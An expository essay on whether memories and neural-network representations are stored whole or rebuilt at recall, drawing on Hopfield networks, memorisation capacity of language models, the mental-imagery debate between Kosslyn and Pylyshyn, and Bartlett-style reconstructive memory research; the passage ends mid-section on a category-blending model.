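# Stored versus reconstructed representations in minds and neural networks

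## What it means to store a representation or to rebuild it

A representation is a state of a mind or machine that stands for something and that the mind or machine uses that way. A mental picture of a chair is a representation, and so is the pattern of numbers that arises inside a language model when it processes the word "chair". Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have asked where these temporary states come from when the thing itself is absent. If a representation is stored in full, a record already contains all the detail that later appears. If it is reconstructed, the mind or network produces it at the time of use from a partial record, general knowledge and a cue, the present input that sets off the recall.

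Suppose a colleague asks Anna in the middle of the morning what was on her kitchen table at breakfast. She pictures the table with a plate on it and a blue mug to the left of the plate. English uses the word "memory" both for this picture and for whatever persisted in Anna between breakfast and the question, which makes the two easy to confuse. The picture itself did not persist, because at ten o'clock, before the colleague asked, Anna was in a meeting and wasn't picturing the table. Something else lasted and allowed her to form the picture. A vivid and complete image could come from a detailed record, or from a sketchy one that she filled in with what she knows about kitchens, so we can't tell from the picture which kind of record she had.

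### What might persist

A stored representation might be a full record. The 17th-century natural philosopher Robert Hooke held a view of this kind. According to John Sutton's entry *Memory* (2004) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hooke thought that ideas in memory were material bodies of definite size, each with its own place on the coils of the brain, and that some executive mechanism later extracted them. Items stored separately need not be complete, but the idea of extraction suggests that nothing new is added to them when they are retrieved. A common objection is that so many records would take up too much room.

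It might instead be a partial record, or a recipe. Anna may have stored only "blue mug, left of the plate", in some neural form, and her knowledge of mugs and her kitchen supplies the rest. The psychologist Daniel Schacter, whom Sutton quotes, describes the engram (the physical trace of an experience in the brain) as "the stored fragments of an episode" and denies that it is the same as the memory.

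Or perhaps only a disposition persisted: Anna's brain changed at breakfast in such a way that a suitable question would later put it into the right state. A wine glass is fragile all day, although no small breakage sits inside it waiting for a knock. Robins (2012), in *The Constructive Trace Theory of Memory*, defends an account of this type. She treats the trace that an experience leaves behind as a capacity to produce representations, and holds that the cue and the surrounding conditions influence what the capacity yields. (Other philosophers dispute whether remembering requires a trace at all.)

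The disposition answer is closer to the other two than it sounds. A glass is fragile because of its structure. Similarly, Anna can picture a blue mug rather than a green one because of something in her brain that would have been different if the mug had been green. This leaves open how much detail that something carries.

The best-known images of memory suggest a full record, but with qualifications. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (Harold North Fowler's 1921 translation), Socrates supposes that every soul contains a block of wax, which takes the imprint of perceptions and thoughts as it would that of a seal ring. People remember a thing for as long as its image lasts. Later he compares memory to an aviary, whose owner possesses all the pigeons but has in his hand only the one he has just caught. This separates what persists from what is present at the time of use, although the bird in his hand is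 the same bird that went in. Locke, in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding* (1690), calls memory "the Store-house of our Ideas" but withdraws most of this comparison within a few lines. For him, ideas are actual perceptions and cease to exist when nobody perceives them, so the ideas in memory are "actually no where". What remains is a disposition, an ability to revive them and "paint them anew".

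### Weights and activations

In an artificial neural network engineers can inspect both what persists and what the network produces at the time of use. Such a network consists of units that hold numbers, loosely modelled on nerve cells, and of connections between them that can be stronger or weaker. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), contrasts these networks with traditional software. Traditional software follows a recipe step by step, whereas a network learns from examples, through training that adjusts the connections. A large language model can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers. One layer of a network computes

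h = f(Wx).

Here x is a list of numbers that describes the input, and W is a table of numbers, the weights (also called parameters), which give the strength of each connection. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights and adds up the results. The function f then applies a simple operation to each sum, commonly keeping positive numbers and turning negative ones into zero. The resulting list h contains the activations. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −1 has a sum of 5 for the input (3, 1), so its activation is also 5. With the same weights, the input (1, 4) gives a sum of −2 and an activation of 0. In a large network, the activations of one layer are the input to the next, and one run from input to output is called a forward pass.

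After training, the weights W stay the same for every input, while the network computes the activations h again on each forward pass. It then discards most of them, though a language model keeps some from earlier words in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recompute them.

A single activation often means little by itself. Researchers look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, such as the colour of an object or the language of a sentence. They usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, and write the whole list of activations as a sum:

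h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ.

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each a is the amount of that feature in the current input. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes this assumption under its usual name, the linear representation hypothesis. It does not hold for every feature. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points to features with a more complicated geometry than a single direction.

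Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the sum with colours. Suppose a network has only two activations to represent red, green and blue. It can give red the direction (1, 0), green (−½, √3/2) and blue (−½, −√3/2), three arrows at 120 degrees to one another. Full red plus full green, which makes yellow, gives (½, √3/2). But different colours can produce the same activations. A dark red with one third red and no green or blue gives (⅓, 0), and so does a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If no more than two of the three colours ever occur together, the activations determine the amounts uniquely. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the general case similarly, with many feature directions of which only a few are active at any moment.

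Training fixes the directions and each input sets the amounts, so the question "is the feature in the weights?" can mean two things. It can mean whether the network has a direction for red at all. If it does, training put the direction there, and it stays there when nothing red is in view. The question can also mean whether red is active now, which the weights alone don't determine, because the amount depends on the input. The word "store" is used in both senses. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) concerns the number of features that activations can carry, and activations are specific to one input. Sutton notices the same double use of "trace" in network models of human memory, where the word can mean either the fleeting pattern or the lasting disposition underlying it.

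### A memory of four units

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how weights can hold a pattern without containing a copy of it. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that would return a whole item from a part of it. In his example, the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should retrieve the full reference to a physics paper, and an ideal memory would retrieve it even if the name were misspelled "Vannier". His network has no layers, and its units act on one another until their states stop changing.

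A network of four units, each with the value 1 or −1, can store the pattern (1, 1, −1, −1). Hopfield's rule sets the weight between two units to the product of their values in the pattern, and no unit connects to itself. The weight between units 1 and 2 is 1 × 1 = 1, and the weight between units 3 and 4 is (−1) × (−1) = 1. The other four weights each connect a 1 to a −1, so they are all −1. Once the units are cleared, only the six weights remain. The network then receives the damaged cue (1, −1, −1, −1), in which the second value is wrong. Each unit in turn multiplies the current values of the other three by the connecting weights and adds up the results. It takes the value 1 if the sum is positive and −1 if the sum is negative.

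| Unit | Value in the cue | Sum from the other three units | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | (1)(1) + (−1)(−1) + (−1)(−1) = 3 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −3 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | (−1)(1) + (−1)(1) + (1)(−1) = −3 | −1 |

The second unit flips and the others stay the same. In the next round the sums are 3, 3, −3 and −3, so no unit changes and the network has settled on the stored pattern. It would have settled there whichever unit had updated first.

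The weights record only which pairs of units agree and which disagree, not the list (1, 1, −1, −1) itself. This leaves two possible patterns, the original and its mirror image, (−1, −1, 1, 1), which has the same agreements and disagreements and hence the same weights. Hopfield points out that the mirror image of a stored state is stable too. A cue with three wrong values would settle there, so the cue determines which of the two patterns the network recovers. The network stores the pattern in the sense that its weights persist between uses, but it also recomputes the pattern each time it is used.

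The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that for a single pattern, one might as well save the list of values. Hopfield's method becomes interesting when several patterns share one set of weights, with each pattern adding its own products to every weight. The Academy compares the result to a landscape with a valley for each pattern, where the network, like a ball, rolls into the nearest valley from wherever the cue has put it. Sharing weights also causes errors. Hopfield found that recall deteriorates badly once the number of patterns exceeds about 0.15 times the number of units. In simulations with 30 units and 5 patterns, a start with up to five wrong values led to the nearest pattern more than 90% of the time. From random starts, about 10% of runs ended in stable states that had no obvious meaning and had never been stored, an error that saving separate lists would not produce.

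### Counting what was kept

With a brain, or with a network of a billion weights, nobody can read off the answer as one can with four units. There is, however, an accounting test. If a detail comes out right, and neither the cue nor general knowledge could have supplied it, then something must have kept it. In the notation of information theory,

kept = H(X | C, G) − H(X | C, G, M),

where X is the detail, C the cue, G general knowledge and M whatever persisted from the experience. H measures uncertainty in bits, and the upright bar means "given". A choice between two equally likely possibilities is one bit, among four it is two bits, and among eight it is three. The first term is the uncertainty that faces someone who has the cue and knows the world in general but has no record of the occasion. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the record as well.

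Suppose that Anna owns eight mugs of different colours and picks one at random each morning. If a colleague later asks her an open question about her breakfast, the question leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about the mug's colour. If she can name the colour reliably, no uncertainty remains, so at least 3 bits persisted. If the colleague had asked whether the mug was blue or green, a right answer would have needed only 1 bit. If all her mugs have handles, she needs no stored information about that morning to say that the mug had one. Reliability matters because a guess at the open question is right one time in eight, whereas ten right answers on ten mornings would happen by luck roughly once in a billion tries.

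The same calculation applies to the four units. Someone who has only the damaged cue, and knows that exactly one of its values is wrong, faces four possible originals, or 2 bits of uncertainty. The weights remove both bits. The network computed the second value at the time of recall, but the information that made it 1 rather than −1 was already in the weights. The test gives the minimum amount of information that must be stored, but doesn't determine its form. The 2 bits could be in a list, a set of weights or some arrangement that nobody has thought of.

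Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, apply a subtraction of this kind to trained models. Their measure is H(X | Θ) − H(X | Θ, Θ̂), where X is the training data, Θ represents the general regularities behind the data and Θ̂ is the trained model. It has no separate term for the cue, which is needed to distinguish what the model stored from what the prompt supplied. They argue that output alone does not prove memorisation, because a model that gives the correct value of 2¹⁰⁰ may have calculated it, and a sufficiently contrived prompt can make a model output almost any string.

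Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small models on random strings, where general knowledge is no help, and found that the amount they stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size whose training text took up around 7 terabytes, roughly two thousand times as much. The rate comes from far smaller models and may not carry over exactly, but text can't be compressed two-thousandfold, so such a model can't keep a full record of its training text. A few gigabytes could still hold a great many passages word for word.

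## Mental images: the objection that stored pictures would take too much room

A language model is too small to keep all of its training text. In the 1970s psychologists discussed a similar argument that people don't remember what they have seen by storing pictures of it, because the pictures would take up too much room. The argument is part of a long dispute about mental imagery, the experience of "seeing" something that isn't there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery*, the phrase "mental image" can mean the experience itself, a picture-like representation that causes the experience, or a representation of any kind that causes it. Hardly anyone today denies that people have the experience, and the dispute is about what causes it.

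In *This Week's Citation Classic*, the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn (1983) recalled how the debate over mental images began. Programmers found it easiest to have computers store information as descriptions, which are strings of symbols whose meaning is set by convention, and many researchers assumed that the mind did the same. Pylyshyn (1973), in *What the Mind's Eye Tells the Mind's Brain*, then argued, in Kosslyn's summary, that the experience of imagery reveals nothing about how the mind stores information. Pylyshyn held that the mind stores everything as descriptions, including whatever underlies a mental image.

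### What a store of pictures would cost

*The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (Anderson, 1978) reports in one sentence the objection that stored pictures would need more room than the brain has. The objection has three premises.

1. A stored picture costs its full detail. A grid of coloured dots takes up as much room for a blank wall as for a crowded market.
2. The views that people can remember are innumerable. A single chair looks different from every angle and distance, and people see thousands of things a day.
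3. The brain is finite.

It follows that the brain doesn't store what people have seen as pictures, or at least not much of it.

A rough calculation gives an idea of the quantities. Suppose that a view consists of a million dots and that each dot needs three bytes for its colour, so that one view costs 3 megabytes without compression. Suppose also that a person is awake for 16 hours a day and keeps views for 50 years. The brain has something like a hundred trillion connections between nerve cells. If each of them held one bit, the total would be 12.5 terabytes. (The one bit is a guess, because nobody knows how much a connection can hold.)

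| One view kept every | Cost per day | Cost in 50 years | Time to fill 12.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | 173 gigabytes | 3,150 terabytes | 72 days |
| minute | 2.9 gigabytes | 53 terabytes | 12 years |
| hour | 48 megabytes | 0.9 terabytes | about 700 years |

The objection therefore works against the idea that the brain films everything, but not against the idea that it keeps one snapshot an hour. It depends mostly on the premise that remembered views are innumerable, though a tenfold compression or a few more bits per connection would also change the answer. Anderson thought the objection had "virtually no force" while people knew so little about the brain's capacity. He added that a memory for pictures could use a coarse grid or leave things out, and that descriptions may take a lot of room too. One model that Pylyshyn favoured had a separate entry for every corner, line, surface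 and object in a scene, and some of the entries were duplicates.

Pylyshyn had another objection, which would apply even if the brain had unlimited room. A grid of dots contains no entry for "lamp" or "living room". If Anna's memory were a pile of such grids, she could find her living room only by working out what each grid showed until she reached the right one. But people go straight to the right image when they hear "my living room". They also forget in meaningful units. Someone might forget the lamp in a room, but not the top left-hand corner of the scene, with half a lamp and part of a curtain in it. And people may remember which objects were in a room but not where they stood, whereas a blurred photograph would be more likely to preserve the layout than the identity of the objects. Pylyshyn concluded, in a passage that Anderson quotes, that a representation of a scene must contain "already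 differentiated and interpreted perceptual aspects".

Anderson answered by attaching labels to the pictures. He imagined a memory of a chess position as several overlapping fragments of the board, connected by arrows and strings of words such as "Knight attacks king". The words lead to a fragment without a search, and each fragment covers a meaningful group of pieces, so the pieces are forgotten in meaningful groups. In his example, some squares are missing and the black king is in the wrong place. Anderson didn't believe in this model and called some of its features "outrageous", but it shows that a memory can be both pictorial and interpreted. The labels don't change how much room the pictures take, which is a reason to treat the two objections separately.

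### A display generated from files

In his 1975 conference paper *On Retrieving Information from Visual Images*, Kosslyn begins by asking the reader what shape a German shepherd's ears are. Most people report forming an image of the dog's head and looking at the ears. Kosslyn compares this image to a picture on a cathode-ray tube, the computer display of the time. A program generates the picture from data that look nothing like it. The glow of the screen's coating starts to fade at once, so an electron beam has to keep redrawing the picture.

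Kosslyn accepted the point about storage, writing that storing the location of every segment of every figure would soon place excessive demands on memory. He suggested that memory holds only a high-level description, from which general routines for drawing lines, arcs and basic patterns construct the picture. The picture then takes up room only while it is in use. Kosslyn could therefore agree that nobody stores finished pictures and still maintain that people use something picture-like when they answer the question about the ears.

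Four years later Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) described a computer program that works this way. The image appears in a grid of cells, the surface matrix, which stands for a "visual buffer" in the brain that they suppose people also use when they see. Parts of the image correspond to parts of the object, and the image preserves the distances between them. The grid has limited extent and resolution, so small details blur together. It is sharpest at the centre, and whatever the program draws on it begins to fade immediately.

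The program's long-term memory contains two kinds of file. One kind records what an object looks like as a list of points in polar coordinates, each with a distance from the centre and an angle. If a corner of a chair's seat is at (2, 30°), doubling the size of the image moves it to (4, 30°), and a quarter turn moves it to (2, 120°). The program can therefore draw the same file at any size and any tilt. Kosslyn and colleagues chose the format because people can form images at different sizes and in different places. They noticed only afterwards that it also predicts that people can form tilted images, for which they had preliminary evidence.

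The other kind of file is a list of facts. It gives the object's parts, where each part attaches, a rough size, the object's category, and the name of the file with the points. It also contains tests for finding a part in an image, such as a search for horizontal lines that cross vertical ones.

Three procedures do the drawing, under the direction of a fourth called IMAGE. PICTURE turns a file of points into a pattern in the grid, at a given size, position and tilt. FIND runs the tests for a part and reports where in the image the part is. PUT adds a new part in the right place. A detailed chair comes about in the following steps:

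1. IMAGE calls PICTURE, which draws a bare chair from the file that holds its overall shape.
2. IMAGE looks through the facts about chairs for further parts. It finds that chairs have cushions, and that a cushion lies flush on the seat.
3. PUT needs to know where the seat is. It calls FIND, which looks up the tests for a seat and runs them on the image that is now in the grid.
4. FIND returns the coordinates of the seat.
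5. PUT works out how large the cushion must be to fit that seat.
6. PICTURE draws the cushion at that size and in that place.

The program calculates the cushion's position in the finished image after it has drawn the chair, rather than reading it from a file, because the position depends on the chair's size and location in the grid this time. If the chair is too small for FIND to detect the seat, the program leaves out the cushion. This would explain why, in Kosslyn's earlier experiments, people formed small images faster than large ones but then took longer to find the parts in them.

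This model saves space in two ways. An outline of 500 points, at 20 bits each, takes 1.25 kilobytes, which is 1/2,400 of the 3-megabyte view above. (The numbers of points and bits are illustrative assumptions, not figures from the model.) The same outline also serves for every size, tilt and position, which weakens the premise that every view needs its own record. The premise still holds in part, because a flat outline of a chair from the front can't be turned into the chair from behind, and the model allows several files for one object. The files are also still lists of points, not so different from the lists of segments that Kosslyn warned about in 1975. Whether they fit in the brain depends on how many objects have their own files and how detailed those files are.

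The model addresses Pylyshyn's objection about searching by using the facts to find the points, which are themselves uninterpreted. The program then interprets the image again whenever it looks for a part. Kosslyn and colleagues agree with the critics that images can't be the only representations in memory. An image of John sitting could stand for John, his head or his bent knees, and something other than an image has to determine which.

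### Are images retrieved whole?

If the brain stored finished images, forming one might be like putting a slide in a projector, which takes no longer for a complicated slide than for a simple one. Kosslyn and colleagues report several experiments that test this. In one, people studied drawings of animals, some more detailed than others, then pictured each drawing and pressed a button when the image was complete. To check that people had pictured the right drawing, the experimenters asked a question about the image and had them pick the drawing out of a pair. The more detailed drawings took longer to picture.

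A control group did the same task without instructions to form an image. They pressed the button once they had "quickly reviewed the properties of the drawing" in their minds, and the amount of detail didn't affect how long they took. So the extra time doesn't come from having more facts to go through. Another experiment makes it unlikely that the whole image appears at once and the extra time comes from people looking it over before they press the button. People pictured sets of objects at various distances from one another, and the time to form the image increased with the number of objects but not with the distances between them. Looking over a widely spaced set should have taken longer, because once the image was formed, moving attention from one object to another took longer for larger distances.

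These results are compatible with the brain storing a complete picture and reading it out one patch at a time. To test that possibility, the experimenters showed people each animal either complete on one page or with its parts spread over two or five pages. The parts were in their correct places on each page, and people had to "glue" them together mentally. Across the experiment, every animal appeared in all three forms. People later needed more time to picture an animal they had learned from more pages, although the finished animal had the same lines and covered the same area. Once they had the image, they found its parts equally quickly in all three cases, so the delay wasn't simply due to being less sure of what the animal looked like.

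In another experiment, people looked at an array of letters with three rows and six columns. The experimenters took the array away and then described it as either "six columns of three" or "three rows of six". People who heard "six columns of three" later took longer to picture it. This is difficult to explain if people stored a picture while looking and simply played it back, since both groups had seen the same array before hearing it described. The description had a similar effect with geometric figures. For example, one group knew a figure as two overlapping rectangles, and another knew it as a central square with four squares attached. The time people took to picture a figure rose linearly with the number of pieces in the description.

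The times are evidence that people assemble images from units when they need them, but weaker evidence of how much detail each unit contains. A person who learned an animal from five pages could have five precise records or five sketchy ones, and either set would take longer to assemble than a single record.

The model also suggests two ways of changing an image within seconds. To make a pictured dog larger, people could gradually move the parts of the present image outwards, which Kosslyn and colleagues call a shift, or let it fade and generate a new one from the files, which they call a blink. The time people need grows with the amount of change, which indicates that they usually shift when left to themselves. They were generally slower when the experimenters told them to change the size by a blink. For moving across an image, the shift was faster up to a certain distance, and the blink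 was faster beyond that. People therefore keep an image for a moment, even though they can replace it, because replacing it takes time.

### Tacit knowledge

Many imagery experiments measure how long people take to do something with an image. In the best-known one, people learned to draw a map of an imaginary island with seven objects on it, such as a hut and a tree. They then pictured the map, concentrated on one object and, when they heard the name of another, moved their attention to it. The farther apart the two objects were on the map, the longer they took. A control group only had to decide whether the second object was on the map, and could do so with or without the image. Their response times did not depend on the distance. Kosslyn and colleagues took this as evidence that the image is laid out in something like space.

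Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, has a different explanation. When an experimenter asks people to picture something, they take this as a request to simulate what would happen if they were looking at the real thing. They know that looking across a larger distance takes longer, and they reproduce this in their responses, usually without being aware of it. He calls this tacit knowledge and distinguishes it from the mind's architecture, which stays the same when a person's beliefs and goals change.

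Pylyshyn's illustration is a box that emits short and long pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain other combination. An engineer who opened the box would not find the cause inside, because the pulses are Morse code for English words and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The same box would produce a different pattern if it were given texts in another language. Pylyshyn proposes a corresponding test for imagery. If changing what people believe about the imagined scene changes the result, the result comes from their beliefs and not from the architecture.

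Some evidence suggests that people's beliefs affect how long they take to scan a mental image. Richman, Mitchell and Reznick, whose work Kosslyn and colleagues discuss, gave people a map with two roads of the same length, one marked 80 miles and the other 20. People took longer to move along the road marked 80 miles in their image. The researchers also asked people who hadn't taken part in a scanning experiment to predict how long they would need, and these people predicted longer times for longer distances. Kosslyn and colleagues replied with two questionnaires. They told 29 people that some pairs of objects on the map were related, like a tree and grass, and others weren't. These people predicted 1.66 seconds for related pairs and 2.93 for unrelated ones, although no such difference occurs in real scanning. Another 26 people read that objects close together might be hard to tell apart,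 and predicted longer times for short distances, the opposite of what happens. People's predictions therefore follow what a questionnaire suggests, and can't show why the real times come out as they do. The road signs are stronger evidence. They show that beliefs can affect scanning times, though not that beliefs are responsible for the effect of distance when there are no signs.

Pylyshyn's explanation fits the scanning of images better than their formation. Someone who simulates looking at an array of letters has no reason to take longer when the array is called "six columns" than when it is called "three rows", since the real array would look the same. Pylyshyn could reply that thinking of six things takes longer than thinking of three, whatever form the thoughts have. That may be right, but he would then be conceding that people assemble the image from parts when they form it. The two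 sides are closer on storage than on whether the result is a picture. Pylyshyn says he doesn't really believe that imagery is the same as other reasoning, but he adopts this as a null hypothesis because he thinks nobody has properly said how they differ.

### What behaviour can't settle

Anderson had argued in 1978 that experiments of this kind could never decide between pictures and descriptions. An experimenter sees only what goes into a person and what comes out. A theory of what happens in between has to include both a representation and the processes that work on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

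Write E for the process that turns a stimulus S into an internal representation, T for whatever the mind then does to the representation, and D for the process that turns the result into a response. The response is D(T(E(S))). Now take a rival theory with a different kind of representation, E*(S), and suppose that a rule f translates the representations of the original theory into those of the rival one to one, so that E*(S) = f(E(S)) and f⁻¹ translates back. The rival can then use the processes

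T*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))) and D*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)).

Each translation by f meets a translation back, they cancel out, and D*(T*(E*(S))) is the same response as before.

In mental rotation, for example, people take longer to decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed the further it is from upright. In Kosslyn's program, the dots of the letter rotate in small steps, so a larger turn needs more steps. A description with separate entries for shape and tilt could produce the same pattern. A process that lowers the tilt by 10 degrees at a time needs 12 steps to get from 120 degrees to zero, and six from 60 degrees.

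Kosslyn and colleagues object that nothing in a description requires small steps, or any change to the tilt at all, because a process could compare the shapes and ignore the tilt. A picture can't show a shape without also showing its tilt. They also find the formal argument uninteresting, since adding an operation and its inverse to a theory only makes it clumsier. Anderson would reply to the point about steps that a program can just as easily turn a picture by 180 degrees in one step, so the small steps are an extra assumption in both theories. He grants that simplicity and efficiency may narrow the choice, but thinks that only "decisive physiological data" could establish whether the representation is a picture.

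His argument has a limit that matters for storage, which is that the translation f must be one to one. If the original theory has different representations for a blue mug and a green one, the rival theory must too. The two theories therefore differ in the form of the record but not in how much information it holds. The accounting test can still use behaviour to put a lower bound on that amount.

### How much detail people keep

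Both Kosslyn's compact files and Pylyshyn's descriptions suggest that people retain little of what they see. Pylyshyn points to research on change blindness, in which two versions of a picture alternate and people have great difficulty spotting even a large difference near the middle. People seem to retain very little of a scene from one glance to the next unless they attend to it.

Memory tests, however, suggest that people can remember thousands of pictures. In *Learning 10,000 Pictures* (1973), Lionel Standing showed people 10,000 pictures over five days, for five seconds each. Two days later he showed them pairs of pictures, one old and one new, and they picked the old one 83% of the time. Someone who remembers a fraction p of the pictures and guesses on the rest would be right in p + (1 − p)/2 of the pairs, so a score of 83% corresponds to remembering 66%, or about 6,600 pictures. Such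 memories fade. In an earlier experiment by Roger Shepard with 612 pictures, the score was almost perfect straight afterwards but only 58% after four months, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Standing's result could be compatible with very sketchy records. If the old picture shows a dog on a beach and the new one shows a train, three or four words about each picture would be enough to choose correctly. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details*, made the choice harder. They showed people 2,500 objects for three seconds each, then asked them to pick the one they had seen from a pair. People chose correctly 92% of the time when the alternative was a kind of object that hadn't appeared before, 88% when it was another object of the same kind, such as a different mug, and 87% when it was the same object in a different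 state or pose, such as a drawer that was now open. Participants didn't know in advance which objects would be tested or how. A record containing only the word "mug" would have left them guessing in the last two cases, so they had kept more than the category for most of the objects.

Brady and colleagues converted these scores into bits, with a model by the psychologist Thomas Landauer. Suppose that memory holds a random code of b bits for each object, and that people have to guess when the code of the new object happens to match one that is already there. Half of all guesses are right, so an error rate of 8% implies a match in 16% of the pairs. The probability of a match with at least one of 2,500 codes is

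1 − (1 − 1/2ᵇ)²⁵⁰⁰,

and this is 0.16 if b is about 13.8. Telling one mug from another mug requires additional bits. An error rate of 12% implies a match in 24% of the pairs, roughly one in four, which takes about 2 bits. The 13% errors for changes of state come to about 2 bits more. The total is 17.8 bits per object, enough for some 228,000 different codes.

This is more detail than a list of names would contain, but at this rate all 2,500 objects together need less than 6 kilobytes. A single view in the calculation above takes 3 megabytes. The real figure for the objects is probably higher, because the tests covered only a few kinds of difference and the brain's codes are unlikely to be as efficient as those in the model. Even so, people could achieve these scores without storing anything like a photograph.

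The numbers also help to explain why people can recognise a picture that they couldn't have described or drawn. In a recognition test, the picture is in front of them and supplies the shape of the handle, the shadow and the exact shade of blue. The memory only has to favour this picture over the other one, and one bit is enough for that if it happens to be a bit that distinguishes the two. In a recall test, people have to produce the details themselves. With 18 bits, Anna could pick out her mug from a couple of hundred thousand possibilities that somebody else had drawn, but to draw it herself she would have to fill in the rest from what she knows about mugs. People could therefore be excellent at recognising pictures even if their records were far too small to serve as pictures.

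### The same neurons in seeing and imagining

Researchers can now look for the physiological evidence that Anderson thought might settle the matter. Magnetic pulses that disturb the earliest visual area of the cortex also interfere with imagery, which suggests that imagery depends partly on that area. Kosslyn (2003) describes how a memory of a spatial arrangement, once active, sets off a pattern of activity in the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. The brain can then process this pattern much as it would one from the eyes. But brain scans measure the combined activity of many cells, so they can't show whether the same individual cells are active in seeing and in imagining.

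*A Shared Code for Perceiving and Imagining Objects in Human Ventral Temporal Cortex*, a 2024 preprint by Wadia, Rutishauser, Tsao and colleagues, reports recordings from single neurons in patients who had electrodes implanted to treat their epilepsy. The neurons were in a region on the underside of the brain that responds to objects. About 80% of those that responded to pictures each had a preferred direction in a space of visual features, and fired more strongly the further an object lay along that direction. The researchers could reconstruct what a patient was looking at from the firing rates. When the patients then imagined particular objects, around 40% of the neurons with a preferred direction became active again, firing more strongly for imagined objects that lay further along it.

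These findings support Kosslyn's claim that people regenerate a perceptual state when they imagine something. The neurons fire when the patient sees a lamp and again when the patient imagines it, and they can respond to other things in between. The recordings don't show where the record that makes the second response possible is stored, or how large it is. They also give less support than one might expect to the idea that a mental image is literally a picture, because a set of firing rates along feature directions is a list of amounts, and the neurons needn't be arranged like the parts of the lamp.

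## Recall filled in from typical characteristics

Someone with a sketchy memory of a place can fill the gaps with typical characteristics, the features such places usually have. These additions are mostly right, which makes them hard to distinguish from remembered details. Psychologists have therefore tested people's memory for places that lack something typical.

In an experiment by Brewer and Treyens (1981), 86 psychology students each spent about 35 seconds in a room that looked like an office, believing they were waiting for the experiment to start. The room contained a desk, a typewriter, a coffee pot and shelves, as well as some things that few offices have, such as a skull. The experimenter then took the students elsewhere and unexpectedly asked what they had seen. Of the 30 who wrote down everything they could recall, 29 listed the desk and 8 listed the skull. Nine listed books and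 three listed a filing cabinet, although the room had neither.

Anyone who knows offices could have guessed the desk, so the 29 correct answers are weak evidence that these students had kept a record of it. The eight students who recalled the skull provide better evidence, because neither the question nor general knowledge of offices would have suggested one. By the accounting test, they must have kept something from the visit. The books came from general knowledge, perhaps helped by a memory of the shelves, but the experiment doesn't show when the students added them. A student who glanced at the shelves and assumed they held books might have stored that assumption during the visit, then accurately recalled what she had stored.

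Removing the books also makes general knowledge look less useful than it is, as Steyvers and Hemmer (2012) say of such studies in *Reconstruction from Memory in Naturalistic Environments*. If 95% of offices have books, someone who always answers "books" will be right 95% of the time in ordinary life but wrong every time in this experiment.

### The War of the Ghosts

Half a century earlier, the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett had studied this kind of filling in. In *Remembering* (1932) he described how English readers recalled "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale. In the story, a young man joins a war party in canoes and hears during the battle that he has been hit, though he feels no pain. He concludes that his companions are ghosts. At home he tells people what happened, and at sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

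DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces one reader's version of the story from 20 hours later. The canoe has become a boat. One man declines to join the party "on the ground of family ties", whereas in the original he says that he might be killed and that his relatives don't know where he is. The ghosts are now the enemy rather than the young man's own side. The reader changed these parts, which connect the story, but kept its strangest detail, the something black that comes out of the young man's mouth.

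Bartlett attributed such changes to a schema, an organised body of past experience that pulls people's memory of a new story towards what they find familiar. He published examples rather than counts, and for decades other researchers couldn't reproduce his main result, that the same person makes more and more errors when recalling the story repeatedly. Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure closely, testing people after 15 minutes, one week and six months. According to Van Selst's course notes *Cognition* (2013), people forgot more of the story over time, and they distorted and rationalised what they recalled.

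The time between tests probably explains many of the earlier failures. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, Wheeler and Roediger found that people's recall, even of "The War of the Ghosts", improves from one test to the next when the tests are close together, but that people forget when the gaps are long. Retelling a story is therefore not harmful in itself.

Bartlett also had people pass material along a chain, each person learning it from the previous person's version. *Bartlett revisited* compares this method with repeated recall by one person, using lists of related words. The number of correct words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list several times, but fell sharply along a chain. The dramatic changes to a story passed along a chain are therefore poor evidence of what happens in one person's memory. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that Bartlett also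 reported several cases of impressively detailed and accurate recall, which he tried to explain with the same theory, so his results don't show that memory is always inaccurate.

### Blending a memory with an average

Stories are difficult to measure, so later researchers turned to quantities such as position and size. Huttenlocher, Hedges and Duncan (1991), in *Categories and Particulars*, asked people to remember where in a circle they had seen a dot. People misplaced the dots towards the middle of each quarter of the circle, as if they had combined a rough memory of the position with a typical position for that quarter. For a single quantity the theory is

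recalled value = w × remembered value + (1 − w) × category average,

w = category variance / (category variance + memory-noise variance).

The category variance measures how much members of the category differ, and the memory-noise variance measures how much memories differ from the true values. Each variance is the square of a typical distance, called the spread. The weight w is close to 1 if memories are precise or the members vary a great deal, and close to 0 if memories are poor and the members are much alike.

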